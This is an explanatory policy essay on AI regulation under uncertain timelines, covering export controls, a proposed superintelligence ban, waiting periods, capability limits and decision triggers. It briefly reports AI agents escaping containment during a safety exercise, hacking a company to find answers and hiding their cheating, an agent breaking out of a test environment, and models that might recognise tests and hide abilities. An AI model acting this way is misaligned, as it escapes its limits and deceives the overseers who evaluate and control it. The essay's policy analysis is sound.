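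Critics object less to the reports than to having many different state laws. OpenAI does not want today's AI to face a "50-state patchwork". In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though his order could not repeal them. The definitions in California's law are also harder to update than those in the EU's. From 2027 a state department must recommend changes to them each year, but only the legislature can make those changes.

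The closest energy measure is EIA's yearly survey of oil and gas reserves. Congress created the agency in 1977, when officials were arguing over how much gas was left, and its figures have been useful in times of both shortage and glut. But oil companies all report barrels under common rules, whereas each AI company largely chooses its own tests. The surveys also rest on an act of Congress, so a new president could not end them with a signature, as Trump ended Biden's AI order.

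### Export controls on AI chips

The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and a year later rewrote the test for which chips are covered. The test multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence. Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. Because the limit is fixed and chips keep improving, it holds Chinese buyers further behind the best chips each year. The growing gap was deliberate. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that in such technologies the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

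In January 2026 the department loosened the rule for chips that score below 21,000, which include Nvidia's much faster H200. It began judging each licence application on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse.

The chip export controls help most if powerful AI arrives soon. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If AI that could decide a war arrives in 2028, a chip shortage that adds a year to that lead would matter a great deal. If it arrives in 2045, Chinese companies will have had two decades to learn to make their own chips, and the controls give them a strong reason to do so. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has made this objection for years. Nvidia wants to sell to China, but the objection holds on any long timeline. Supporters can reply that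 the government can drop the controls later, though it can't take back the experience that Chinese chipmakers will have gained.

The nearest precedent for the chip export controls is the 1975 ban on exporting crude oil, which did not cover gasoline and diesel. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 had a similar gap, because Chinese companies remained largely free to rent the restricted chips in data centres outside China. But Congress wanted to keep a fuel at home, whereas the chip controls are meant to hold back a rival, so they can succeed even while they cost American companies money. In this respect the United States is closer to the Arab exporters of 1973, whose customers found other suppliers.

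### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence. Sanders's office had announced it on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Congress has not passed the bill. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

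The ban that Sanders and Casar propose in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the systems it covers in a way that reflects an expectation about AI progress. It would apply to any system that can, or could easily be made to, "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and to any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Developers would have to pause advanced AI work until a new federal agency was running and had written its rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

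Today's best models already match most people on a broad range of tasks, so a court could find that the ban applied as soon as it passed. On a long timeline, the bill's broad definition would forbid products that millions of people use, decades before the danger that justifies the ban. That is a far greater burden than the bill's title suggests. A ban limited to systems much more capable than any human would restrict almost nothing until somebody was close to building one. The pause has a similar problem because it has no end date. If the agency took five years to write its rules, the pause would last five years.

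Supporters answer that the danger is close and that they can already point to examples. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders's announcement referred to an incident in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the firm Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. If the timeline is short and there is a real chance of losing control, even a badly drafted ban could do more good than harm. But it would bind only developers within reach of American law, so its value on a short timeline would depend heavily on whether other countries cooperated. The bill would make international agreements and export controls US policy.

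President Carter's 1977 attempt to stop the Clinch River breeder reactor is the closest energy precedent for a ban on superintelligence. He acted partly to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, but several governments kept building breeders. Cost eventually did more than American restraint to stop them, since breeders lost money and were easy to give up. Companies expect enormous profits from superintelligence, so a ban would have to withstand much stronger commercial pressure.

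### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, based his case partly on a drastic acceleration in AI since the summer, so his plan starts from a short timeline. On 30 November he followed it with an outline for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the front of the field. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles, and Parekh gives their content:

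- Companies would assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to help improve the next one.
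- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond set levels of ability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

Congress has not turned the outline into law. Parekh writes that several heads of AI companies agreed with the September essay within hours, but Huang disagreed and officials in Washington called it a hoax. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

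The wait is the part that most clearly depends on a forecast. It is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a 60-to-90-day wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Safety and security staff can use a new model during the wait, but researchers trying to make future models more capable cannot.

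How much a wait slows a company depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the wait lasts W days, and research runs at speed s₁ with the old model and s₂ with the new one. The researchers do W × s₁ of work during the wait, which would have taken W × s₁ ÷ s₂ days with the new model. The company therefore loses

W × (1 − s₁ ÷ s₂) days.

The table applies this to a 60-day wait, with invented speeds. A speed of 1 is research without any help from AI.

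| Speed with old model | Speed with new model | Days lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.10 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 |

If AI helps researchers only a little, as many people with long timelines believe, the rule delays a company by about three days per model. The delay becomes substantial only when AI is speeding up research a great deal, which is when supporters want it. Few of the 1970s energy measures had a comparable advantage, and it is a considerable one.

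People with short timelines complain that the delay is too small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up AI research. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two. The 60-day wait gave about two days of delay per day of waiting, so a one-year delay would take a wait of about six months after every new AI model, and probably more, since the 14-day wait gave more delay per day. These figures depend on a forecasting model that has had trouble matching its makers' own estimates of progress, but the formula above also implies a short delay.

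Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will follow once self-improvement takes off, so six 14-day waits would total at most 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with most of this. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he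 would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. They disagree less about when powerful AI will arrive than about how long it takes to make it safe, and nobody has good evidence on that.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after the September essay, accepts that unregulated competition is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The November outline partly meets this objection because outsiders would do the testing, but it doesn't settle whether regulators would have to prove that a model is dangerous before blocking it or companies would have to prove that it is safe. Regulators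 would rarely act in time under the first rule, and under the second the power to block models could become a general halt on either timeline.

Among the energy measures, the wait most resembles the gap Congress left between the first synthetic fuel plants and their copies, which was too short for anyone to learn much from the first plants. A wait of two weeks or two months could fail in the same way if testers need longer to find out what a new model does. But a synthetic fuels program that paused lost no customers to a rival, whereas an AI company that waits alone can fall behind. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legally required wait would remove that disadvantage against American competitors but not against Chinese ones.

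A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "significantly more capable", so the rule needs a way to measure capability.

### OpenAI's limits on measured ability

On the day Amodei published his outline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, offered a different plan. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The plan does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, because each limit applies whenever a model reaches that level of capability.

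It does need a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed one eight days earlier. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage of training in which it learns from a very large collection of writing. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. If p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then

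loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Cutting the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers perplexity from 7.4 to 6.7. Pachocki argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that this kind of training produces, so perplexity tracks the source of progress. Unlike a compute threshold, it also reflects gains in efficiency.

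In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published as a reply on 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released his company's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not register the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining and rewards a model for solving problems. Second, companies could easily game it. Third, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that reached the limit could stop pretraining and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning, and its models would keep improving while their loss stayed the same.

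Energy policy had a trigger with the same fault. The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing rule did not apply in 1979 because members lost less than 7 percent of their supply, yet the price of oil more than doubled. Members had chosen a trigger they could measure, lost supply, but the damage came through price. Governments still had time to act by agreement after the oil trigger failed, whereas a model that became dangerous without reaching the perplexity limit might leave them none. But several measures together would be harder to evade, and Pachocki's proposal already allows for measures other than loss.

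Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay proposing the plan does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to one that didn't. A well-chosen limit would restrain companies if the timeline is short and would not hold them back for years if it is long. A limit set too high would do nothing, and one set too low would become a ban. OpenAI can claim that it has already made a sacrifice. It says it suspended both training and tests of its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a secure test environment. It also says shared rules are necessary because careful companies otherwise fall behind.

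### Europe's computing centres

Governments can also respond to a forecast by building infrastructure. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, according to a Xinhua report on a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin. The Commission's original 2025 plan described centres of around 100,000 advanced chips each for training very large models, with private investors providing much of the money. The plan therefore assumes that the best AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, and that Europe will be worse off if it has to rent that computing power from others.

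The centres would be useful on a wider range of timelines than their nearest energy equivalent, the synthetic fuel plants of the 1980s. A plant that makes oil at $60 a barrel loses money when oil costs $12, but hospitals, universities and companies can use computing power whether or not superintelligence is near. But computing equipment ages much faster than a fuel plant. The Great Plains gas plant was still running 25 years after it opened. If two-thirds of the €30 billion goes on chips that last five years (an invented split), the EU and its partners will have to replace €4 billion of equipment a year to keep the centres current.

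The timeline matters most for how fast to build. If the price of computing halves in three years, spending €10 billion on chips now and €10 billion three years later would buy 50% more computing than spending all €20 billion now. On a long timeline, building in stages is therefore clearly better. On a short one, the later chips could come too late to matter, and so might the earlier ones, since large data centres take years to plan, connect to the grid and fill. Supporters value the centres mainly for independence, because a country that relies on American computing could lose access in a crisis. Sceptics can reply that private companies are already building data centres at a record pace, and that public money may pay for some that these companies would have built anyway.

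### The measures sorted

In the table, a measure is worthwhile on a given timeline if its benefits would probably outweigh its drawbacks. The waiting period is the hardest to place because on a long timeline it has little benefit but also only minor drawbacks. It is therefore much less risky than the ban, which is in the same group.

| Measure | State in December 2026 | What the placing rests on |
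|---|---|---|
| **Pays on both timelines** | | |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Cheap, and incident reports are useful at any pace of progress |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect January 2027 | As for SB 53 |
| US reporting order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | As for SB 53, though an order was too easy to cancel |
| Amodei's risk assessments and evaluators | Proposal | Modest cost, and they apply to a few companies |
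| **Pays mainly on a short timeline** | | |
| US export controls on AI chips | In force, loosened January 2026 | A long timeline gives China time to make its own chips |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal; Anthropic waits 14 days | Small gain on a short timeline, small loss on a long one |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not passed | The definition may already cover today's models |
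| **Pays mainly on a long timeline** | | |
| EU delay to duties for high-risk uses | Agreed; duties begin December 2027 and August 2028 | Standards must still fit AI when they arrive |
| **Depends on details not yet settled** | | |
| EU threshold of 10^25 operations | In force | Whether the Commission keeps the number up to date |
| Amodei's blocking powers and ability levels | Proposal | Who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous |
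| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal | Where the limits are, who checks, and whether the measure covers reinforcement learning |
| EU computing centres | Planned | How fast the EU builds them, and whether private firms would have built them anyway |

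## Designing AI rules that work on short and long timelines

The AI rules most clearly worth having on any timeline are also weak. Several writers, including some who disagree sharply about when powerful AI will arrive, have therefore tried to design a policy that would give governments real power without requiring them to guess the date.

### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest case that governments should avoid heavy AI regulation for now and spend the time learning how to regulate. The case depends on four assumptions: AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did could arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it; any technology with major military importance will need some government oversight; and governments need years to build institutions that can provide that oversight.

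They want companies to report on their strongest models and the law to protect employees who warn the government about dangers. They would also fund government testers, help companies guard their models against theft, and hire more technical experts than current laws require. Taxpayers would pay nearly all the cost. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

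Winter and Bullock distrust detailed early rules because lawmakers have often guessed wrong about technology. In 1992 Congress regulated home copying of digital music, and the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending, apparently, less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it overstates how far the model fell below the threshold, but the bill still would not have covered it. An agency could have changed the threshold quickly, whereas the legislature would have needed to pass another bill.

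Their fourth assumption matters most, because a government that could assemble capable regulators in weeks could wait. The energy record supports this assumption, since the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's board had no quorum until sixteen months after President Carter signed the law creating the corporation.

The "radical" part is harder to accept. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, since even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the money. Sarma and colleagues point out that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution. Congress took a similar approach when it planned to spend $88 billion on synthetic fuels. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times what the United States gives its counterpart, so a large American increase is easy to defend. But a shortage of experts would limit what an unlimited budget could buy.

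Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, reaches a similar position out of greater suspicion of regulation. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, he guesses that AI able to learn and plan as people do will first appear between 2029 and 2035. He would act on that guess in his own life, but wants much more confidence before recommending rules that cost other people money, because rules are hard to undo.

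Ball also set a trigger for changing his own position. He opposed SB 1047 because models in 2024 could not reflect on their reasoning and catch their own mistakes, and he publicly promised to reconsider if that changed. OpenAI released such a model, o1, in September 2024, and a year later Ball supported SB 53, the California law now in force. The promise worked in that the evidence changed his mind, but SB 53 took effect some fifteen months after o1 appeared, which would be a long delay on a short timeline.

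### Acting on more than one timeline

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025) that he had always recommended "no regret" actions, which help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. They included independent testing, better monitoring of the economy, security at AI companies, and investment in chip factories and electricity. He concluded that these would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

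If the timeline is long, Clark expects to regret the steps that might be enough. Security strict enough to stop spies would make researchers miserable and slow their work. Compulsory outside testing before release would add delay and provoke a backlash. Dramatic public warnings about a particular misuse could lead people to ignore later warnings if the misuse never happened. Clark's company, Anthropic, would have to pay for the testing and security, which is a reason to check his view that they have such serious drawbacks. Anthropic's head has since proposed compulsory testing.

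New power stations look out of place on Clark's no-regret list because they pay off only if there is enough demand for their electricity. Most forecasters in the 1970s expected far more demand than there was. Building generators for AI data centres is likewise a bet on AI demand, even if it is a good one.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, considers how people who want to reduce AI risk should divide their effort. It separates how likely a timeline is from its leverage, meaning how much good an action would do on that timeline. It compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. If automation comes in 2027, few people will have prepared, so each person's work counts for more. With later automation, the change will probably be slower and institutions will have more time to respond.

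Forethought also estimates that a future in which humanity keeps control is worth 30 to 50 percent more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point if automation comes in 2035 is therefore worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if it comes in 2027. Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and officials should probably concentrate on short timelines, and donors on somewhat longer ones, since money takes years to spend well. These are rough judgements, as Forethought says, but a similar division of labour makes sense for governments, where a security agency can plan for 2028 while a labour ministry plans for 2040.

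Neither energy officials nor AI regulators can wait for disputes over forecasts to end. In *Broad Timelines*, Forethought compares officials to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as usual just because experts think it could also stay quiet. Uncertainty about AI will probably last until the change is under way, and by then officials will only have time for hasty responses.

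In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published by Asterisk in November 2025, three of the people behind *AI 2027* and the two behind *AI as Normal Technology* agree on several measures despite being at opposite ends of the dispute. They want AI developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They also want governments to hire people who can follow the technology. They think AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that a secret burst of self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous.

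Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about what happens if AI becomes much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the safety will come from controls outside the model, such as limits on what it can reach. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls would fail against superhuman systems, which would make it essential to train AI to have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

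The essay's shared forecasts have held up less well than its shared policies. All five expected that AI matching top humans at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year, AI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and the *AI 2027* group had moved its forecast for replacing human AI researchers to 2027. The policy measures have not needed revision because none of them depended on the forecasts.

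### Robust decision making

The usual way to choose a policy under uncertainty is to give each possible future a probability and pick the policy with the best average result. This works badly when experts can't agree on the probabilities, and it lets opponents attack the forecast without discussing the policy. Researchers at RAND developed an alternative called robust decision making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the method is meant to improve decisions without trying to improve predictions.

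Analysts using the method start with the available policies and specify the goals, the uncertain quantities, and a model that connects them. They simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures and search the results for the conditions that make it fail. They may find that a policy fails only when a technology stays expensive and demand grows quickly. They then revise the policy to handle those conditions, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a response prepared in advance, and test it again.

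An early study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. Its model had thirty uncertain inputs, and the researchers chose 1,611 combinations of input values that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Those combinations produced mid-21st-century emissions that differed by up to a factor of ten. The researchers could not have determined from the historical record which combination was right, but using taxes and subsidies together performed well across most of them.

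In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues for applying the method to AI. He thinks that policies built on a single forecast lead to gridlock when people disagree about the forecast and to overconfidence when they agree on it.

Analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best one for the future that actually happened. A cautious government can pick the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table shows this comparison for three AI policies. The numbers are invented and represent the total cost to society, including the cost of the rules and any damage from AI.

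| Policy | Cost, short timeline | Cost, long timeline | Regret, short | Regret, long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Strict licensing now | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Capacity plus a trigger | 30 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Waiting does no harm if powerful AI is decades away, but it is a disaster if AI arrives soon. Licensing does best on the short timeline but delays useful products for years on the long one. The third policy funds testers and reporting now and introduces licensing only when a set trigger is met. It is never the best choice but never far from the best, so its largest regret is only 10.

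This result assumes that the trigger works. Suppose that on the short timeline it fails with probability p, and that a failure costs 100, the same as waiting. The average cost of the third policy on that timeline becomes

30 × (1 − p) + 100 × p = 30 + 70p,

and its regret becomes 10 + 70p. That exceeds licensing's largest regret of 40 once p is above 30 ÷ 70, or about 43 percent. A government that expects its trigger to fail half the time should prefer licensing, by this test.

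A government willing to put a probability on the short timeline can use the same table to compare the policies' average costs. With a trigger that always works, the third policy has the lowest average cost if the chance of a short timeline is between about 7 and 78 percent, so nearly everyone in the timeline dispute could support it. If the trigger fails half the time, the range shrinks to between about 13 and 44 percent. A reliable trigger would therefore do more to bring the two sides together than a better forecast.

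### Triggers on measured ability

The 1978 ban on gas in existing power stations was tied to a date. If it had been tied to a measured shortage instead, it would never have taken effect, and nobody would have needed to repeal it. AI rules that begin on a fixed date have the same weakness. They start too late if timelines are short, and before anyone knows what they should require if timelines are long.

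A rule can instead take effect when a model shows a specified ability. AI companies already make promises like this, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments". For example, a company may promise to tighten security and monitoring if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Winter and Bullock want governments to write rules the same way.

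Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the trigger for each policy to the harm it addresses. Security rules should take effect based on what a model can do in tests, before anyone outside the company uses it. Help for displaced workers can begin after actual job losses, though the government has to build the payment and retraining systems years earlier. They also suggest that officials should rethink a long timeline if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

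That second sign may be close. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes regular public figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, so leading the work falls short of automating it, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Still, a number that rises that far in six months could pass almost any threshold before a legislature finished debating a response, so the law has to specify the response in advance.

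Triggers can also miss what they are meant to catch. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability, so OpenAI added safeguards and limited some access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking, completing a long simulated attack in six of ten attempts, against two for GPT-5.5. But it activated no protocol under Anthropic's safety policy, which had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic sensibly restricted the model to selected organisations anyway, but nothing would have obliged a less careful company to do the same. A common list of thresholds, set by a regulator, would close this gap.

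Companies can also game a trigger, even without meaning to. Once a test matters, developers train towards it, and some of its questions end up in the training data. Sarma and colleagues report that the best scores on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge from 2020, rose from about 43 percent to 86 percent in three years, after which the test barely distinguished leading models. They also note that Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model on a public leaderboard, not the version it released. The usual remedies are to keep questions secret, replace them often, and let outsiders run several tests at once. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators the same access as its own risk staff, which would make deliberate gaming harder. These measures help little if a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities.

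Regulators can reduce the risk of acting too late by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level, but this produces false alarms. In the invented example, a false alarm brings in licensing on a long timeline and adds 35 to the cost, while a missed warning on a short timeline adds 70. An early trigger is therefore worth its false alarms unless the short timeline is less than half as likely as the long one. Mengesha warns that repeated false alarms also damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to weaken it, which the example leaves out.

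Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers. AI has passed many milestones that once sounded alarming, and governments did not change course after any of them. Sarma and colleagues think people will argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, so an indicator should prompt a fresh assessment instead of a fixed response. That is sensible when the response is expensive and hard to reverse, but if officials have only weeks, an assessment could take all of that time. A compromise is to make a small response automatic, such as a sixty-day hold on release with outside testing, and require officials to explain in public any decision to impose a longer measure.

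Mengesha adds that a trigger is of little use if nobody knows how others will respond when it fires. In experiments modelled on climate change, players had to contribute jointly to avoid a catastrophe. When they were unsure where the danger point was, they contributed too little, even though they all wanted to avoid the catastrophe. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and agencies would file their planned responses to specified emergencies. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

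### Review and expiry dates

The sunset clause in the 1975 oil law put the burden of passing a new law on the opponents of decontrol instead of on President Carter.

Rules justified by a forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon, such as a pause or a compulsory wait before using a new model, should expire unless the legislature renews them. If the forecast is wrong, a company that profits from the rule will have to win a vote to keep it. Cheap rules that help on any timeline, such as incident reports, don't need an expiry date.

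A rule with an expiry date could lapse just when it is needed, because Congress often fails to pass anything. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. Making the expiry conditional could reduce this risk. For example, a waiting period could end after three years unless AI had come to do more than a stated share of the leading companies' research, in which case the period would continue for another year. This brings back the problem of measurement, but deadlock would no longer end the rule while the evidence of danger was strong. Expiry dates can also fail to end rules on time. Congress postponed the end of the oil allocation program three times.

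### Paying for results

The government lost over a billion dollars on its loan guarantee for the Great Plains gas plant, but its price guarantee for Union Oil's shale plant cost nothing while the plant did not work. The lesson is to pay for results, so that the builder carries the risk of failure.

Governments could buy AI safety tools in this way. An agency might offer a fixed sum for a monitoring system that catches 95 percent of planted sabotage attempts in tests the seller has never seen. If nobody succeeded, the offer would cost little more than the tests. Small research groups can't always afford to work for years before being paid, so grants would still suit early research, where federal energy funding also did well. Paying for results would also require good tests, because a monitor trained to spot planted sabotage might miss the real kind.

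### Keeping forecasts out of long contracts

The states that wrote fuel price forecasts into long-term power contracts under PURPA left customers overpaying when fuel prices fell. Governments now face similar choices when they buy computing power.

Suppose a government agrees to pay €1 billion a year for ten years for a fixed amount of computing each year, and the price of computing halves every three years (an invented rate). At each year's market price, the same computing would cost about €4.4 billion in total instead of €10 billion. A contract that resets the price to the market rate every year would avoid nearly all of the loss. The supplier would charge something for carrying the risk, and a supplier with a new data centre to pay off might refuse.

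A law can lock in a forecast as firmly as a contract can. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, which amounted to a forecast that AI would need no state regulation until 2035. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Winter and Bullock object that the states would have lost their powers before anyone had decided what federal rules would replace them.

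### Emergency powers and their upkeep

The Strategic Petroleum Reserve was worth having under any forecast, but it was in poor repair when the country needed it most, and nobody could predict when a president would open it. A power to halt the training or release of a dangerous model would need better rules for both upkeep and use. The law should describe the evidence that permits a halt, limit how long a halt can last without approval from a court or legislature, and require a published explanation.

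Winter and Bullock deliberately leave new emergency powers out of their plan. They think the government has already abused such powers, citing the Department of War's threat to use measures meant for foreign adversaries against Anthropic after a contract dispute. This is a serious objection to broad powers, but a narrow power with written conditions is harder to misuse, and having one makes a frightened government less likely to use a broad one. Winter and Bullock also suggest forbidding officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders, which would limit the harm from any power the government abused.

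Upkeep needs its own budget. Mengesha expects that without steady funding, monitoring of AI indicators will shrink to occasional check-ins that give no early warning, much as repairs at the oil reserve fell behind. A yearly drill would help by exposing failures that officials can show the budget committee. For example, they might try to halt a pretend model and find that the only person who knows the procedure has left.

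### A second reason for the rule

Congress passed the appliance standards without an oil shortage because they also lowered household bills. AI measures with a second use should also be able to last through a decade without a crisis. Better security at AI companies protects them against ordinary thieves as well as spies looking for superintelligence. Government testers can also check the AI that hospitals and tax offices buy.

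The risk of ordinary theft justifies paying for basic security, but probably not for security strict enough to stop a hostile state. A government that wants the stricter kind would have to justify it by the possibility that AI timelines are short, and set an expiry date for it.

### Whether capacity would become control

Regulators who have powers tend to use them. Winter and Bullock call this the "giving the government a hammer" objection, and reply that most of the measures they propose only gather information and that elected officials can supervise agencies. The history of energy policy suggests this reply is partly right. The government created an agency in 1977 to collect energy statistics, and the agency has done so ever since without taking control of anything. But Nixon's ninety-day price freeze led to nine years of oil price controls.

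The main difference is that no company's income depended on the statistics agency's decisions, whereas refiners earned money from the price controls and defended them. This is a reason to keep the people who measure AI in a separate agency from the people who can restrict it. Separation would also protect the measurements from the kind of pressure officials put on the 1977 study of natural gas.

A reader of Ball's article replied that caution also locks a country in, because AI politics may become too bitter for good rules to pass later. This is a fair criticism of building capacity without setting a trigger for action. If the legislature agrees on the trigger and the response in advance, it votes while debate is still fairly calm.

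### Whether these measures are too weak for the worst case

In the invented example, a failed trigger caused a loss of 100. If failure could instead mean a permanent catastrophe, with a loss of 10,000, licensing looks better once the trigger's chance of failure exceeds about 0.3 percent, and no trigger is that reliable.

However, this assumes that licensing always works. Licensing relies on the same tests as the trigger, companies can deceive regulators as easily under either, and developers abroad can ignore both. Licensing is therefore better only if it fails noticeably less often than the trigger. That is plausible, because a licensing office examines every model without waiting for a trigger. But nobody has measured either failure rate, so people who fear catastrophe and people who don't can both defend their choice.

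The other weakness is that a trigger helps only if it fires early enough for the response to work. If making powerful AI safe takes months, testers, a prepared law and an early trigger may be enough. If it takes many years, as Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project believes, no test of today's models could give enough warning, and the only adequate policy would be to slow down before the evidence was clear. Someone who agrees with him should regard the third policy in the table as a serious mistake, even if its trigger works well.

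Winter and Bullock tell such people to support government capacity anyway, because stricter measures had no realistic chance of becoming law. That claim is harder to defend now than it was in April 2026, because there has since been a bill to ban superintelligence, and the heads of AI companies have publicly called for a slowdown. Their advice still holds, because a licensing office, a pause and an international treaty would all need people who can tell what a model can do, and governments have too few of them.
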